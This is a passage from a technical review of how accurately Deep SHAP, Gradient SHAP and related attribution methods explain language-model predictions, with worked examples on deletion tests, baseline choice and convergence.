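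The advantage of the two fast methods grows with the length of the text and the size of the background sample. For a short text and a single baseline, Gradient SHAP's advantage is modest. Permutation sampling had an error of about 0.025 on DistilBERT with 1,440 runs. If the error scales with the inverse square root of the number of runs, it would be about 0.047 with 400 runs, which take the same compute as 200 Gradient SHAP draws. Gradient SHAP would need an error below 0.047 with those 200 draws to be the better choice on these excerpts. Deep SHAP takes only three passes, fewer than the 15 runs that permutation sampling needs for a single random order of 14 tokens.

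Published speed-ups, such as the tenfold one that Chen and colleagues reported on digits, depend on how many samples the slower method uses. A user who accepts more error can use fewer samples and finish sooner. Permutation sampling can also avoid the factor of $K$ by drawing a new baseline for each random order, which adds noise but no bias.

A language model's forward pass produces scores for all possible next tokens at once, so the black-box estimators can reuse the same runs to explain several outputs, whereas Deep SHAP and Gradient SHAP need more backward passes. The black-box estimators also work when a model returns only its outputs, as with many commercial services, provided it accepts text with masked or replaced tokens.

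The estimators' own calculations also add computing time. On Fumagalli and colleagues' laptop, the regression in OddSHAP took almost all the estimation time beyond 10,000 coalitions, excluding the model runs, and its running time grows with the cube of the number of coalitions. The model runs will usually take most of the time for a large language model, but the regression may take longer for a small classifier.

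### Mismatched comparisons

An error measurement is valid only if the approximate and exact values describe the same game. One set may explain the logit, as DeepLIFT's developers recommend, while the other explains the probability, and this mismatch is easy to overlook. Suppose a sentiment classifier receives "fine, very good" and its logit is 0 at the baseline. "Fine" adds 1 to the logit, "good" adds 3, and "very" adds another 3 only if "good" is present. A sigmoid turns the logit into a probability.

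| Token | Exact Shapley value for the logit | Exact Shapley value for the probability |
|---|---|---|
| fine | 1 | 0.121 |
| very | 1.5 | 0.013 |
| good | 4.5 | 0.365 |
| Sum | 7 | 0.499 |

Changing the output from the logit to the probability reverses the order of "fine" and "very". Once "good" is present, the probability is already 0.95, so "very" can raise it only slightly, while "fine" alone raises it from 0.50 to 0.73. Gradient SHAP's expected scores are exact for this logit, and so are Deep SHAP's if it applies the two-player rule to the product of "very" and "good". Yet testing these scores against the Shapley values for the probability would give a rank correlation of 0.5 and a very large RMSE.

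A mismatch in the baseline can also hide an error. For the minimum function at $(2,1)$, the Rescale rule gives scores of 0 and 1 with a zero baseline, while the exact values are 1/2 each. With the baseline $(2,0)$, the exact values are 0 and 1. Comparing the Rescale scores for the zero baseline with the exact values for $(2,0)$ would therefore show perfect agreement, although both scores are wrong by 1/2.

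In text, this happens when the reference calculation replaces absent tokens with a mask token and the fast method starts from zero embeddings, or when one method uses a single baseline and the other a background sample. Comparing the sums is a quick check, because completeness requires two correct calculations for the same game to have the same total. In the sentiment example, the totals of 7 and 0.499 reveal the mismatch. In the baseline example, both totals are 1 despite the mismatch, so the settings still need to be compared directly.

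Even with matched settings, the exact reference treats whole tokens as players, while Deep SHAP treats embedding coordinates as players. Separating the effect of this difference from Deep SHAP's approximation error would require a second reference, computed over coordinates. DistilBERT has 768 coordinates per token, so a 14-token excerpt has 10,752 of them. A single random order of these coordinates would take 10,753 model runs, about two-thirds as many as enumerating all coalitions of whole tokens.

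## Experiments that delete tokens or plant known evidence in language models

Enumerating coalitions is feasible only for short texts, so researchers often judge attribution methods on language models by deleting the highest-ranked tokens and recording how the output changes, by planting words whose role they already know, or by comparing the attributions with words that people marked as relevant. These experiments work on texts of any length, but none measures how far an attribution is from the Shapley value.

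### What a deletion test measures

Deletion tests usually report two numbers. Let $R$ be the $k$ tokens with the highest attributions. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the output when those tokens are absent, and sufficiency is the drop when only those tokens remain:

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=f(x)-f(x\text{ without }R),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=f(x)-f(R\text{ alone}).$$

A good ranking has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Many tests average both over several values of $k$.

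If the test replaces tokens with the same baseline that the Shapley game uses, both numbers are differences between coalition payoffs. With $k=1$, comprehensiveness is the top token's leave-one-out score, which is only one of the contributions that its Shapley value averages. Deleting a 14-token text one token at a time uses 15 of its 16,384 coalitions.

Suppose a film review contains the words "superb", "brilliant" and "funny". Either "superb" or "brilliant" alone raises a classifier's score by 0.6, and having both adds nothing more. "Funny" always adds 0.2. The full score is 0.8, and the exact Shapley values are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2.

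| Attributions for superb, brilliant, funny | Comprehensiveness, $k=1$ (higher is better) | Sufficiency, $k=1$ (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 (exact) | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 5, 5, −9.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

All three rows sum to 0.8, so they all pass a completeness check. The second row is wrong but scores better on comprehensiveness than the exact values, because deleting one of two interchangeable words has no effect. The third row has very large errors but gets the same test results as the exact values, because the test uses only the ranking.

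### Planted words and words that people mark

Researchers plant evidence by adding an artificial word to the training texts of one class, so that a model can learn to classify by that word alone. They insert the word into other texts to confirm that the model relies on it, then check whether an attribution method ranks it first.

Planting a word gives the experiment a known right answer only for that word's rank, so attributions of 0.5 and 50 can both pass. Even exact Shapley values can do poorly if another word has the same effect. Suppose the planted word and "awful" each raise a score from 0 to 1 alone, and the score stays at 1 when both are present. Each word then has a Shapley value of 1/2, so the planted word only ties for first place.

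Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, gave each word in a ten-word vocabulary a known weight between −1.5 and 1.5. They generated random sequences of about 15 words and drew each label with log-odds that depended linearly on the word weights. Two-layer ReLU networks learned this rule well, apart from some estimation error. Transformers trained on the same data gave almost the same output however often a sequence repeated the word "perfect", and adding layers did not help.

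The planted weights therefore described the data but not the transformers. An attribution method that returned those weights would have misdescribed the model, yet a test that used them as the right answer would have scored it as correct. Planted evidence can test an attribution method only if the model has learned to use that evidence.

Tests that compare token scores with human judgments have a similar weakness, since a model may rely on words that no reader would mark. Leemann and colleagues used restaurant reviews in which people had marked the relevant words. They measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen marked word scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one. Random scores would give an AUC of about 0.5.

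The paper that introduced SLALOM, a simple model of how a transformer combines words, also tested it. SLALOM gives each word a value, which is the output the word would produce alone, and an importance, which determines how strongly the word counts beside others. The average AUC across BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 was 0.716 for the values and 0.724 for the importances.

On film reviews, the values had an average rank correlation of 0.643 with the weights of a naive Bayes classifier, which weights words by how often they occur in each class. The importances had a correlation of only 0.338. The two sets of scores were therefore very different, but the test of agreement with human marks hardly distinguished them. That test also ignored the scores' signs, because it used absolute values and the marks have no signs.

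### The clinical language-model study

*A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience*, first released in January 2026, mentions Gradient SHAP by name. The study explains the predictions of ModernBERT, a transformer classifier, on text generated from patient records in ADNI, a large Alzheimer's research project. In the two-class task, the model distinguished people with mild cognitive impairment from healthy controls with 72% accuracy.

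Evidence on Deep SHAP is missing. An appendix lists six attribution methods, including Layer DeepLIFT SHAP, the layer version of Deep SHAP. The main text instead lists layer conductance, a relative of Integrated Gradients, and the results tables for ADNI include layer conductance but not Deep SHAP.

The study does not score the methods by deletion. It uses sparseness, which is higher when a few scores account for most of the total, and two measures of stability. Relative input stability (RIS) compares the scores $\phi(x)$ with those for nearby inputs $x'$ that get the same predicted class:

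$$\text{RIS}=\frac{\lVert x\rVert}{\lVert\phi(x)\rVert}\,\max_{x'}\frac{\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(x')\rVert}{\lVert x-x'\rVert}.$$

Relative output stability (ROS) has the same form, with the model's outputs in place of the inputs. Lower values mean more stable scores. These are the results for 200 people with mild cognitive impairment.

| Method | Sparseness | RIS | ROS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation | 0.524 | 23.15 | 33.91 |
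| Layer conductance | 0.397 | 12.40 | 23.15 |
| Gradient × activation | 0.328 | 5.61 | 16.93 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.319 | 5.62 | 16.94 |
| Raw activation | 0.316 | 14.30 | 25.55 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.298 | 5.62 | 16.93 |

Gradient SHAP was among the most stable methods and ranked in the middle for sparseness. Its results were close to those of Integrated Gradients and of gradient times activation, which computes a single gradient and uses no baseline. ROS and RIS ranked the methods almost identically, and their values differed by about 11 in every row, so ROS added little information.

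A method can be stable and sparse without giving accurate scores. By the study's formulas, a rule that gives all the credit to the first of the 512 features for every text would have a RIS and ROS of 0 and a sparseness of 0.998 out of a maximum of 1, which is better than any method in the table. Feature ablation had the worst stability, although it directly measures how removing a feature changes the output. All six methods score features of the model's last layer rather than its input tokens.

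The study mainly proposes inserting a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a layer's activations as a larger set of features, few of which are active at once. For Gradient SHAP on healthy controls, it reports a highly significant drop from 0.433 to 0.134 as a gain in stability. However, the results table lists these numbers as sparseness values, and the study defines lower sparseness as worse. RIS barely changed, from 5.633 to 5.620. In the three-class task, the autoencoder lowered Gradient SHAP's sparseness for controls but raised it for both groups of patients.

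In a further check, similar to a test of agreement with people, GPT-5.1 read the characters that an attribution method had highlighted and guessed which of two files came from patients. The check covered only three versions of the study's own method, TEO, and GPT-5.1 guessed correctly for all three in both two-class tasks. One version mostly highlighted task labels and other artefacts, according to the study, so a correct guess did not require a sensible explanation.

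### Deletion results for related methods

Leemann and colleagues ran a deletion test, in which lower scores are better, on three transformers using film reviews. They tested Integrated Gradients and a sampling version of SHAP, but not Deep SHAP or Gradient SHAP.

| Method | BERT | DistilBERT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLALOM, fitted to texts with deleted words | 0.023 | 0.024 | 0.050 |
| SHAP by sampling | 0.026 | 0.029 | 0.042 |
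| LIME | 0.024 | 0.027 | 0.230 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.030 | 0.023 | 0.069 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.557 | 0.495 | 0.454 |
| Plain gradient | 0.611 | 0.508 | 0.493 |

Integrated Gradients did far worse than sampling SHAP on every model and only slightly better than the plain gradient. This is consistent with the near-zero correlation that You et al. found between Integrated Gradients and leave-one-out scores for BERT. The result suggests that Gradient SHAP with a single baseline may also rank tokens poorly, but it does not show how Gradient SHAP would rank them with a background sample.

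We can conclude less about Deep SHAP from this result. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which also uses a backward pass, came close to the best methods on BERT and did best on DistilBERT. A backward pass can therefore rank tokens well on this test, but Deep SHAP uses different rules, and You and colleagues found large differences even between two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation.

Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, compute Shapley values for a game built from attention weights and compare them with scores from perturbation- and gradient-based methods. They multiply each attention weight by its gradient, with negative gradients set to zero, and average the results over all heads and layers. In the simplest version, a coalition's payoff is the sum of these averages for attention from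 the classification position to the coalition's tokens.

Because this payoff is a sum, each token's Shapley value is its own average and can't be negative. In the baseline game, a word that lowers the model's output can have a negative Shapley value. Eggen and colleagues acknowledge that their scores reflect the model only as far as the substitute game does. A good deletion result for this method would therefore not show that it approximates the Shapley values that Deep SHAP and Gradient SHAP are meant to estimate.

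### Unnatural text and shared baselines

The usual objection to deletion tests is that they run the model on text unlike its training data. If a review loses its ten most important words, the output may change because the remaining text is garbled, not because those words carried the evidence. Exact Shapley values for a baseline game have the same problem, since most coalitions are also unnatural text. The objection therefore applies when deletion is used to measure how the model handles ordinary text. More natural replacements would not bring the test closer to the Shapley values of a baseline game, because they would change the game.

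A deletion test also favours methods that represent a missing token the same way the test does. Suppose a classifier gives a review a score of 0.70, and replacing one word changes the score as follows.

| Word replaced | Score with a zero vector | Score with a mask token |
|---|---|---|
| fine | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| meal | 0.60 | 0.50 |

A method that correctly measures the score drop when each word is replaced with a zero vector ranks "fine" first, and one that does the same with mask tokens ranks "meal" first. Masking the top-ranked word lowers the score by 0.05 for the zero-vector method and 0.20 for the mask-token method. Replacing that word with a zero vector lowers it by 0.30 and 0.10, respectively. Both methods are correct for their own baseline, but the one that matches the test's baseline does better.

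This may explain part of the gap in Leemann and colleagues' results. They fitted the version of SLALOM in the table to texts with randomly deleted words, much as LIME does, so it learned from the kind of change that the test makes. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because LIME did poorly on GPT-2 and layer-wise relevance propagation did well without deleting anything.

### Controlling how much text remains

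*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) addresses a different source of unfairness. It starts from two earlier measures that use random deletion, Soft-NS for sufficiency and Soft-NC for comprehensiveness. Each token has a score $s_i$ between 0 and 1, which is the probability of keeping the token's embedding in Soft-NS and of removing it in Soft-NC. A zero vector replaces every removed embedding.

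The measures then compare the model's next-token probabilities $p_j$ for the original text with the probabilities $p'_j$ for the altered text, using the Hellinger distance:

$$D=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\sqrt{\sum_j\bigl(\sqrt{p_j}-\sqrt{p'_j}\bigr)^2}.$$

Let $D_0$ be this distance when every embedding is zero. The two measures are

$$\text{Soft-NS}=\frac{\max(0,\;D_0-D_{\text{keep}})}{D_0},\qquad \text{Soft-NC}=\frac{D_{\text{remove}}}{D_0},$$

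and higher is better for both. The scores now affect the result through their size as well as their order. Huang and Chan point out that this makes comparisons unfair, because a method with a higher average score keeps more tokens for Soft-NS and removes more for Soft-NC. For example, a method that gives every token 0.9 will usually beat one that gives every token 0.1 on both measures, although neither method distinguishes between tokens.

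Their remedy is to raise all the scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average probability equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m s_i^{\alpha}=\pi,$$

where $m$ is the number of tokens. Every method then keeps or removes the same expected number of tokens. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0 to 1 and report the area under the resulting curve. In the example above, the two uninformative methods would now get the same result.

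This makes comparisons between rankings fairer, but it does not bring the test closer to the Shapley value. The scores 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 give the same results for every $\pi$ as their squares, 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01, so the test cannot determine which set has the right sizes. Deep SHAP and Gradient SHAP also produce negative scores, which the user must first convert to the range from 0 to 1. Taking absolute values treats a strongly negative token as important, while shifting the whole range upwards treats it as the least important. Scores of exactly zero stay zero for every positive $\alpha$, so if half the tokens have a score of zero, the average cannot rise above 0.5.

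Random deletion covers many more coalitions than a single deletion order does, but the resulting texts are just as artificial. In every draw, some tokens keep their full embedding and the rest have a zero vector, which is a coalition in the zero-baseline game. Methods with a zero baseline also keep their advantage.

Huang and Chan run the test in two ways. In one, the model recomputes its attention weights for the altered text, as it does for every coalition in the Shapley game. In the other, they hold the weights at their values for the original text, so the model runs a different function from the one in the Shapley game, and the test excludes any effect a token has by redirecting attention.

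Huang and Chan test instruction-tuned Llama and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, plus a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The gradient-based methods they compare include Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which are single-baseline relatives of Gradient SHAP and Deep SHAP. Their own method, Grad-ELLM, did well on the controlled version of Soft-NC, but no method dominated on the controlled version of Soft-NS. How methods ranked therefore depended on whether the test removed or kept high-scoring tokens.

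### Whether one score per token can describe a transformer

Leemann and colleagues raise a more basic objection, which would apply even to exact Shapley values. They argue that additive scores cannot describe transformers because transformers cannot represent additive functions of their tokens. An additive function has the form

$$F(t_1,\dots,t_n)=b+\sum_{i=1}^n w_i(t_i),$$

where each token contributes a fixed amount that may depend on its position. They prove that no transformer without position information can compute such a function for texts of every length up to some maximum of at least two tokens. The only exceptions are functions that are constant or depend on the first token alone.

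The proof uses texts that repeat a single token. In a one-layer model, the output depends only on the embedding at the position that feeds the classifier and on the attention output there. The attention weights sum to 1 and every copy of the token has the same value vector, so the attention output is that vector whether the text has one copy or ten, and the model's output is the same for every length. An additive function with $b=0$ and a weight of 1.5 for this token would output 1.5 for one copy and 3 for two. Adding layers does not change this, because each layer receives identical vectors at every position.

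Real transformers have position information, so they could in principle distinguish between the lengths. A fixed marker at the start of the text would also let them do this, because its share of the attention can shrink as the text grows. Leemann and colleagues argue that a network of reasonable size still could not learn to undo the softmax for every possible text. They support this with experiments on unmodified models. In one, they trained BERT on film reviews and gave it two pieces of text, first separately and then joined. For a linear classifier, the log-odds of the joined text equal the sum of the two pieces' log-odds, but BERT's did not.

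The proof depends on changing the length of the text. In the baseline game, absent tokens keep their places, so every coalition has the same length $n$. A transformer can represent an additive function at a fixed length. If a head attends equally to all $n$ tokens, it outputs the average of their values. If each value is $n$ times the token's weight and the later steps are linear, the output is the sum of the weights. The proof therefore does not rule out additive behaviour in the game that Deep SHAP and Gradient SHAP address, although trained models rarely attend equally to every token.

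There is also a more general reply. Leemann and colleagues read attributions as forecasts, so that removing a token with a score of 0.3 should lower the output by 0.3. The Shapley value makes no such forecast. It does not assume that tokens act separately, but divides the effects of their interactions among them. Leemann and colleagues themselves note that one can compute SHAP values for SLALOM, which is not additive. SLALOM's output is a weighted average of the word values,

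$$F(t)=\sum_i\alpha_i\,v(t_i),\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{e^{s(t_i)}}{\sum_j e^{s(t_j)}},$$

where $v$ is a word's value and $s$ its importance. A word's influence therefore depends on which other words are present, but its Shapley value is still well defined once the user chooses an output for the empty text.

The objection still matters for predicting the model's output when words are missing. The maximum, the mean and the minimum of two inputs all have exact Shapley values of 1/2 and 1/2 at $(1,1)$ with a zero baseline. Removing one input lowers the output by 0, 1/2 and 1 respectively, so the drop can't be determined from the Shapley values alone. SLALOM, which gives each word two scores, predicted the outputs of real transformers better than additive scores did. When Leemann and colleagues removed up to ten random tokens from a sentence, SLALOM's squared error was up to 70% lower than that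 of the closest competitor.

Interactions between tokens also affect the accuracy of Deep SHAP and Gradient SHAP. The experiments with BERT and the synthetic data suggest that trained transformers are not additive when the length of the text varies. If they are not additive at a fixed length either, the exactness results for additive models do not apply, and each method's error depends on how it divides the effects of interactions among the tokens.

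## Experiments that vary the baseline, the background sample and the number of draws

Users of Deep SHAP and Gradient SHAP choose an output to explain and a set of baselines, and users of Gradient SHAP also choose the number of draws. Changing the output or the baselines changes the exact Shapley values as well as the estimates, whereas adding draws only reduces sampling noise. Two analyses of the same text can therefore disagree even if neither contains a mistake.

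### A black image or a thousand photographs

Chen and colleagues found that Deep SHAP gives the dark parts of CIFAR-10 photographs little credit against an all-black baseline but much more against a background sample of 1,000 random training images. They confirmed this by adding up the size of the attributions in ten bands of brightness. Integrated Gradients and IME produced the same pattern, so Deep SHAP's propagation rules were not the cause. A perfectly black pixel matches the black baseline, so its exact Shapley value for that baseline is zero.

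The black-baseline scores divide up the difference between the output for this photograph and the output for a black image. The dark pixels are the same in both, so they get no share of that difference. The scores are correct for this narrow comparison, though they have been called biased. The other scores divide up the difference from the average output for ordinary photographs, which is closer to what people usually want to know.

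### The general population or older men

Chen and colleagues' mortality network had four hidden layers of 100 units and an area under the ROC curve of 0.872. When they changed the background for the 74-year-old man from 1,000 random people to 1,000 men over 60, his age and sex became less important, but his physical activity became much more important. Older people are less active than the general population, so his being active set him apart from them.

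Suppose a linear model adds 0.1 to the log-odds of death for each year of age. If the general population has an average age of 50, the man's age scores $0.1\times(74-50)=2.4$. If the older men have an average age of 68, it scores 0.6. Both are exact Shapley values. The first is how much being older than the average person adds to his log-odds, and the second is how much being older than the average older man adds.

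To choose backgrounds systematically, Chen and colleagues grouped the training data into eight clusters by age and sex. They explained predictions for the 1,137 people in the older-male cluster using two backgrounds, that cluster and the general population. They then replaced features with the cluster's average values, in order of attribution. The cluster background gave clearly better rankings, but the test favoured it because the replacement values came from the same cluster. The result supports matching the background to the comparison of interest, but it doesn't show that older men are a better background in general.

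### Artificial baselines for text

Most experiments on text use a single artificial baseline, and researchers disagree about which one is neutral. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a zero vector. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) speculates that this choice is the main reason Integrated Gradients showed no clear pattern in a question-answering example.

Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, objects to using the padding token as a baseline because its vector is untrained and might happen to lie close to a real word. Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, instead suspect that training has changed the padding vector. All three authors prefer the mask token, which stands in for missing words when models such as BERT are trained. Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *More Than Words*, use the unknown token,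 which stands for text outside the vocabulary.

Most models that generate text from left to right have no mask token. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses a mask baseline for a model trained with masks, and argues that ordinary left-to-right models never learned to treat zero or padding vectors as missing information. Sinha Roy and Kundu, however, suggest a zero or padding baseline for GPT models. Bau Lab's course page *Week 7* also lists average embeddings and random text as baselines.

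Sundararajan and colleagues advise checking that the output at the baseline is near zero, so that the scores describe the input alone. Sinha Roy and Kundu measured this output for texts made only of mask or padding tokens. It was about 1.4 for a single token of either kind. At lengths of 25, 50 and 100 tokens, it stayed below 0.1 with mask tokens but ranged from 0.69 to 1.12 with padding. Shapley values can still be used when the baseline output is nonzero, because they divide up the difference between the prediction and that output. However, the scores are then harder to read as an account of the prediction.

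Enguehard ran the most useful comparison for Gradient SHAP. He tested padding and mask baselines on BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, each with three sets of film reviews. The figures below average his nine results for comprehensiveness, with the top 20% of words removed.

| Method | Padding baseline | Mask baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input (no baseline) | 0.086 | 0.085 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.044 | 0.100 |
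| Gradient SHAP | 0.134 | 0.231 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.194 | 0.386 |

Using the mask token as the baseline improved DeepLIFT, Gradient SHAP and Integrated Gradients in all nine settings. Gradient times input has no baseline, so it serves as a control. Its average comprehensiveness hardly changed, but its results on log-odds, another of Enguehard's measures, did change. The test itself may therefore have differed between the two sets of results, and comprehensiveness is the safer measure for this comparison.

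The gap between Gradient SHAP and Integrated Gradients is odd, because the two methods have the same expected scores with one baseline and no added noise. The difference must therefore come from the settings, such as too few draws, added Gaussian noise or a different set of baselines.

Two other studies varied the baseline only for Integrated Gradients. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted words that determined the label in BERT and LSTM classifiers. They tried eight versions of Integrated Gradients, with zero or mask baselines, logits or probabilities, and 100 or 1,000 steps, and concluded that such details can significantly affect whether a method finds the planted words. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* compared zero, mask, padding and mean baselines on a RoBERTa model. It also tested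 Gradient SHAP and DeepLIFT, but chose Integrated Gradients for its precision and moderate computing requirements.

### Real sentences as baselines

A background of real sentences avoids artificial vectors but creates an alignment problem. Both methods subtract the baseline from the input position by position, and the two words at a given position are usually unrelated. Suppose a classifier adds 3 for "superb", subtracts 3 for "dull" and ignores all other words.

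| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | a | truly | superb | film |
| Background sentence | the | film | was | dull |
| Score | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

"Film" gets as much credit as "superb" because it replaces "dull". The scores are exact for this baseline, but a reader would wrongly conclude that "film" has a positive weight in the classifier. A large background sample helps because a token's score in this classifier is its own weight minus the average weight of the background words at its position. If positive and negative words are spread evenly over the positions, every token loses about the same amount and the ranking is correct.

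The length of the background sentences also matters. SHAP requires background data in the same format as the input, so longer sentences must be truncated, which may remove the decisive word, and shorter ones must be padded. With a padded sentence, SHAP compares the input's first words with real words and its last words with padding. Choosing background sentences of about the same length as the input reduces both problems.

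Background sentences, like artificial baselines, are safest when they keep the input's start and end markers, padding and attention mask, and differ only in the words. Otherwise the end marker of a short background sentence may line up with a word in the middle of the input, and that word's score will include the effect of removing an end marker. The input and baseline should also have identical position embeddings. In a model that adds position vectors to word vectors, setting the combined vector to zero removes the position as well as the word, so the token's score mixes the effects of both. Replacing only the word vector avoids this. The problem doesn't arise with rotary embeddings because the model applies them inside the attention layers.

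### Paths that stay near real words

Gradient SHAP and Integrated Gradients compute gradients at mixtures of word vectors. Three variants of Integrated Gradients are designed to make those mixtures more realistic.

Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, replace the straight line between the input and the baseline with a path through points close to real words. The algorithm starts at the input word, picks one of its nearest neighbours in the vocabulary, and adjusts that word's coordinates so that each lies between the input and the baseline. It then repeats the search from the chosen word until it reaches the padding vector. On DistilBERT with short reviews, this reduced the average distance from points on the path to the nearest real word from 0.344 to about 0.23. Comprehensiveness was 0.310, compared with 0.248 for Integrated Gradients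 and 0.216 for Gradient SHAP. They report that their method beat the others in eight of nine settings.

It is less clear that staying near real words caused the improvement. Distance from real words correlated with the log-odds results at only 0.32 on average. In Enguehard's experiments, the stepping-stone method beat Integrated Gradients with padding, by 0.245 to 0.194 on average, but lost to it with the mask token, by 0.269 to 0.386. Replacing padding with the mask token therefore improved on Integrated Gradients' padding result more than changing the path did.

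Sinha Roy and Kundu place evenly spaced points on the straight line from the baseline to the input and move each to a nearby word, so that the path stays close to the line. On DistilBERT with short reviews, they report a comprehensiveness of 0.389, against 0.248 for Integrated Gradients. Their Integrated Gradients figures in this test are identical to Sanyal and Ren's, which used padding as the baseline, while their own method used the mask token, so the comparison changes both the path and the baseline. Enguehard got 0.445 on the same kind of model and data using a straight line and the mask token. Sinha Roy and Kundu's method also left a median completeness gap of 25% and took six times as long as Integrated Gradients for the same number of steps.

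Enguehard's own method, Sequential Integrated Gradients, moves one word at a time from the mask token to its real embedding while all other words stay in place. It had the highest average comprehensiveness with both baselines, 0.393 with padding and 0.413 with the mask. But completeness now holds for each word separately:

$$\sum_c \text{SIG}_{ic}=f(x)-f(x\text{ with token }i\text{ masked}),$$

where $c$ runs over the coordinates of token $i$. The right-hand side is the token's leave-one-out score. With enough steps, the whole path calculation therefore returns a number that two model runs would give directly, and Enguehard's final normalisation does not change the ranking. This helps to explain the good deletion results, since deletion is what the score measures. It does not bring the scores closer to Shapley values. For $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at $(2,1)$ with a zero baseline, both leave-one-out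 scores are 1, while the exact Shapley values are 1/2 each.

| Study | What it varied | Role of Gradient SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Sanyal and Ren | path, with a padding baseline | compared |
| Enguehard | path, and padding or mask baseline | compared with both baselines |
| Sinha Roy and Kundu | path and baseline together | not tested |
| Bastings and colleagues | baseline, steps and output scale | not tested |
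| *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* | baseline and steps of Integrated Gradients | compared |

None of these experiments measured the distance to exact Shapley values, and none tested Deep SHAP with a background sample.

### How scores settle

Published convergence results for text mostly concern the number of evenly spaced steps in Integrated Gradients. Sanyal and Ren give these figures for DistilBERT on short reviews. Log-odds is the average change in the log-probability of the predicted class after removing the top words, so lower values are better.

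| Steps | Completeness gap | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.1% | −0.984 |
| 30 | 3.4% | −0.950 |
| 100 | 1.2% | −0.933 |
| 300 | 0.7% | −0.940 |

The gap fell by a factor of more than 11, but the deletion result hardly changed. Enguehard found the same on BERT, where going from 50 to 250 steps cut the gap from 0.304 to 0.055 but raised comprehensiveness only from 0.345 to 0.352. So the ranking of the top words stabilizes well before the scores do. On the stepping-stone path, however, the gap grew from 2.3% at 10 steps to 11% at 300, which Sanyal and Ren attribute to the longer path.

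Gradient SHAP converges more slowly because its points are random. Taking 30 times as many draws reduces its sampling error by a factor of only about 5.5. Suppose two tokens have true scores of 0.30 and 0.25, and the estimated difference between them has a standard deviation of 1 for a single draw. The chance of ranking them in the wrong order is roughly 46% with 5 draws, 24% with 200 and 1% with 2,000.

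The two sets of padding experiments give some indication of how much such settings matter. Enguehard repeated Sanyal and Ren's tests on the same kinds of model and the same datasets. His comprehensiveness results for Integrated Gradients were within 0.01 of theirs in eight of nine comparisons, but his results for Gradient SHAP were lower in all nine. For BERT on long reviews, he got 0.088 where they had 0.190. Fewer draws or more Gaussian noise would lower the average, because noisier scores rank words less well in every text. Averaging over many reviews should largely cancel the noise in single texts, but it would not remove this effect.

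The size of the background sample also limits accuracy. With more draws, Gradient SHAP converges to its expected score for the baselines in the sample, which varies from one sample to another. If a token's single-baseline score has a standard deviation of 0.5 across all possible baselines, the standard error is about 0.05 with a sample of 100 and about 0.016 with a sample of 1,000, and more draws can't reduce it. Deep SHAP makes no random draws, so its only sampling error comes from the choice of background sample.

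### Choosing the background and the draws

Zafar and colleagues measure rank stability by running an explanation method several times on the same text and taking the set of top-ranked tokens from each run. For every pair of runs, they divide the number of tokens that appear in both sets by the number that appear in at least one, then report the median over all pairs. If the top five tokens of two runs have four in common, the overlap is $4/6\approx0.67$. They applied this measure to SHAP values from sampled coalitions and found that scores for whole sentences varied less between runs than scores for tokens. The following procedure uses the same measure for Gradient SHAP.

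1. Choose the output, the tokens that stay fixed, and a kind of baseline that fits the comparison of interest. Draw 100 baselines.
2. Run Gradient SHAP with 200 draws and no added noise, and compute the relative completeness gap
$$\frac{\bigl|\sum_i\hat\phi_i-(f(x)-\bar f_b)\bigr|}{\bigl|f(x)-\bar f_b\bigr|},$$
where $\bar f_b$ is the average output over the background sample. Sanyal and Ren accept an average gap of 5%. If the denominator is close to zero, divide by the sum of the absolute scores instead.
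3. Repeat ten times with new seeds and the same baselines. Record the spread of each token's score and the overlap of the top tokens. If tokens of interest change places, use four times as many draws, which halves the spread.
4. Repeat with ten new background samples. If the spread is clearly larger than in step 3, enlarge the sample.
5. Repeat with another reasonable kind of baseline, and report both results if the rankings differ.

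Deep SHAP does not need step 3, and for this method a gap larger than rounding error points to a missing rule, which adding baselines will not fix. These checks detect noise but not approximation error. Approximation error can only be found by comparing the results with enumerated values on short texts.

### Logits and probabilities

The output scale affects the accuracy of both methods and the meaning of their scores. Suppose token A adds 4 to a classifier's logit, token B subtracts 2, and the logit is 0 at the baseline. A sigmoid turns the logit into a probability, which rises from 0.50 at the baseline to 0.88 at the input.

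| Output and method | Token A | Token B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit, all three methods | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| Probability, exact Shapley value | 0.62 | −0.24 | 0.38 |
| Probability, Deep SHAP (Rescale) and Gradient SHAP (expected) | 0.76 | −0.38 | 0.38 |

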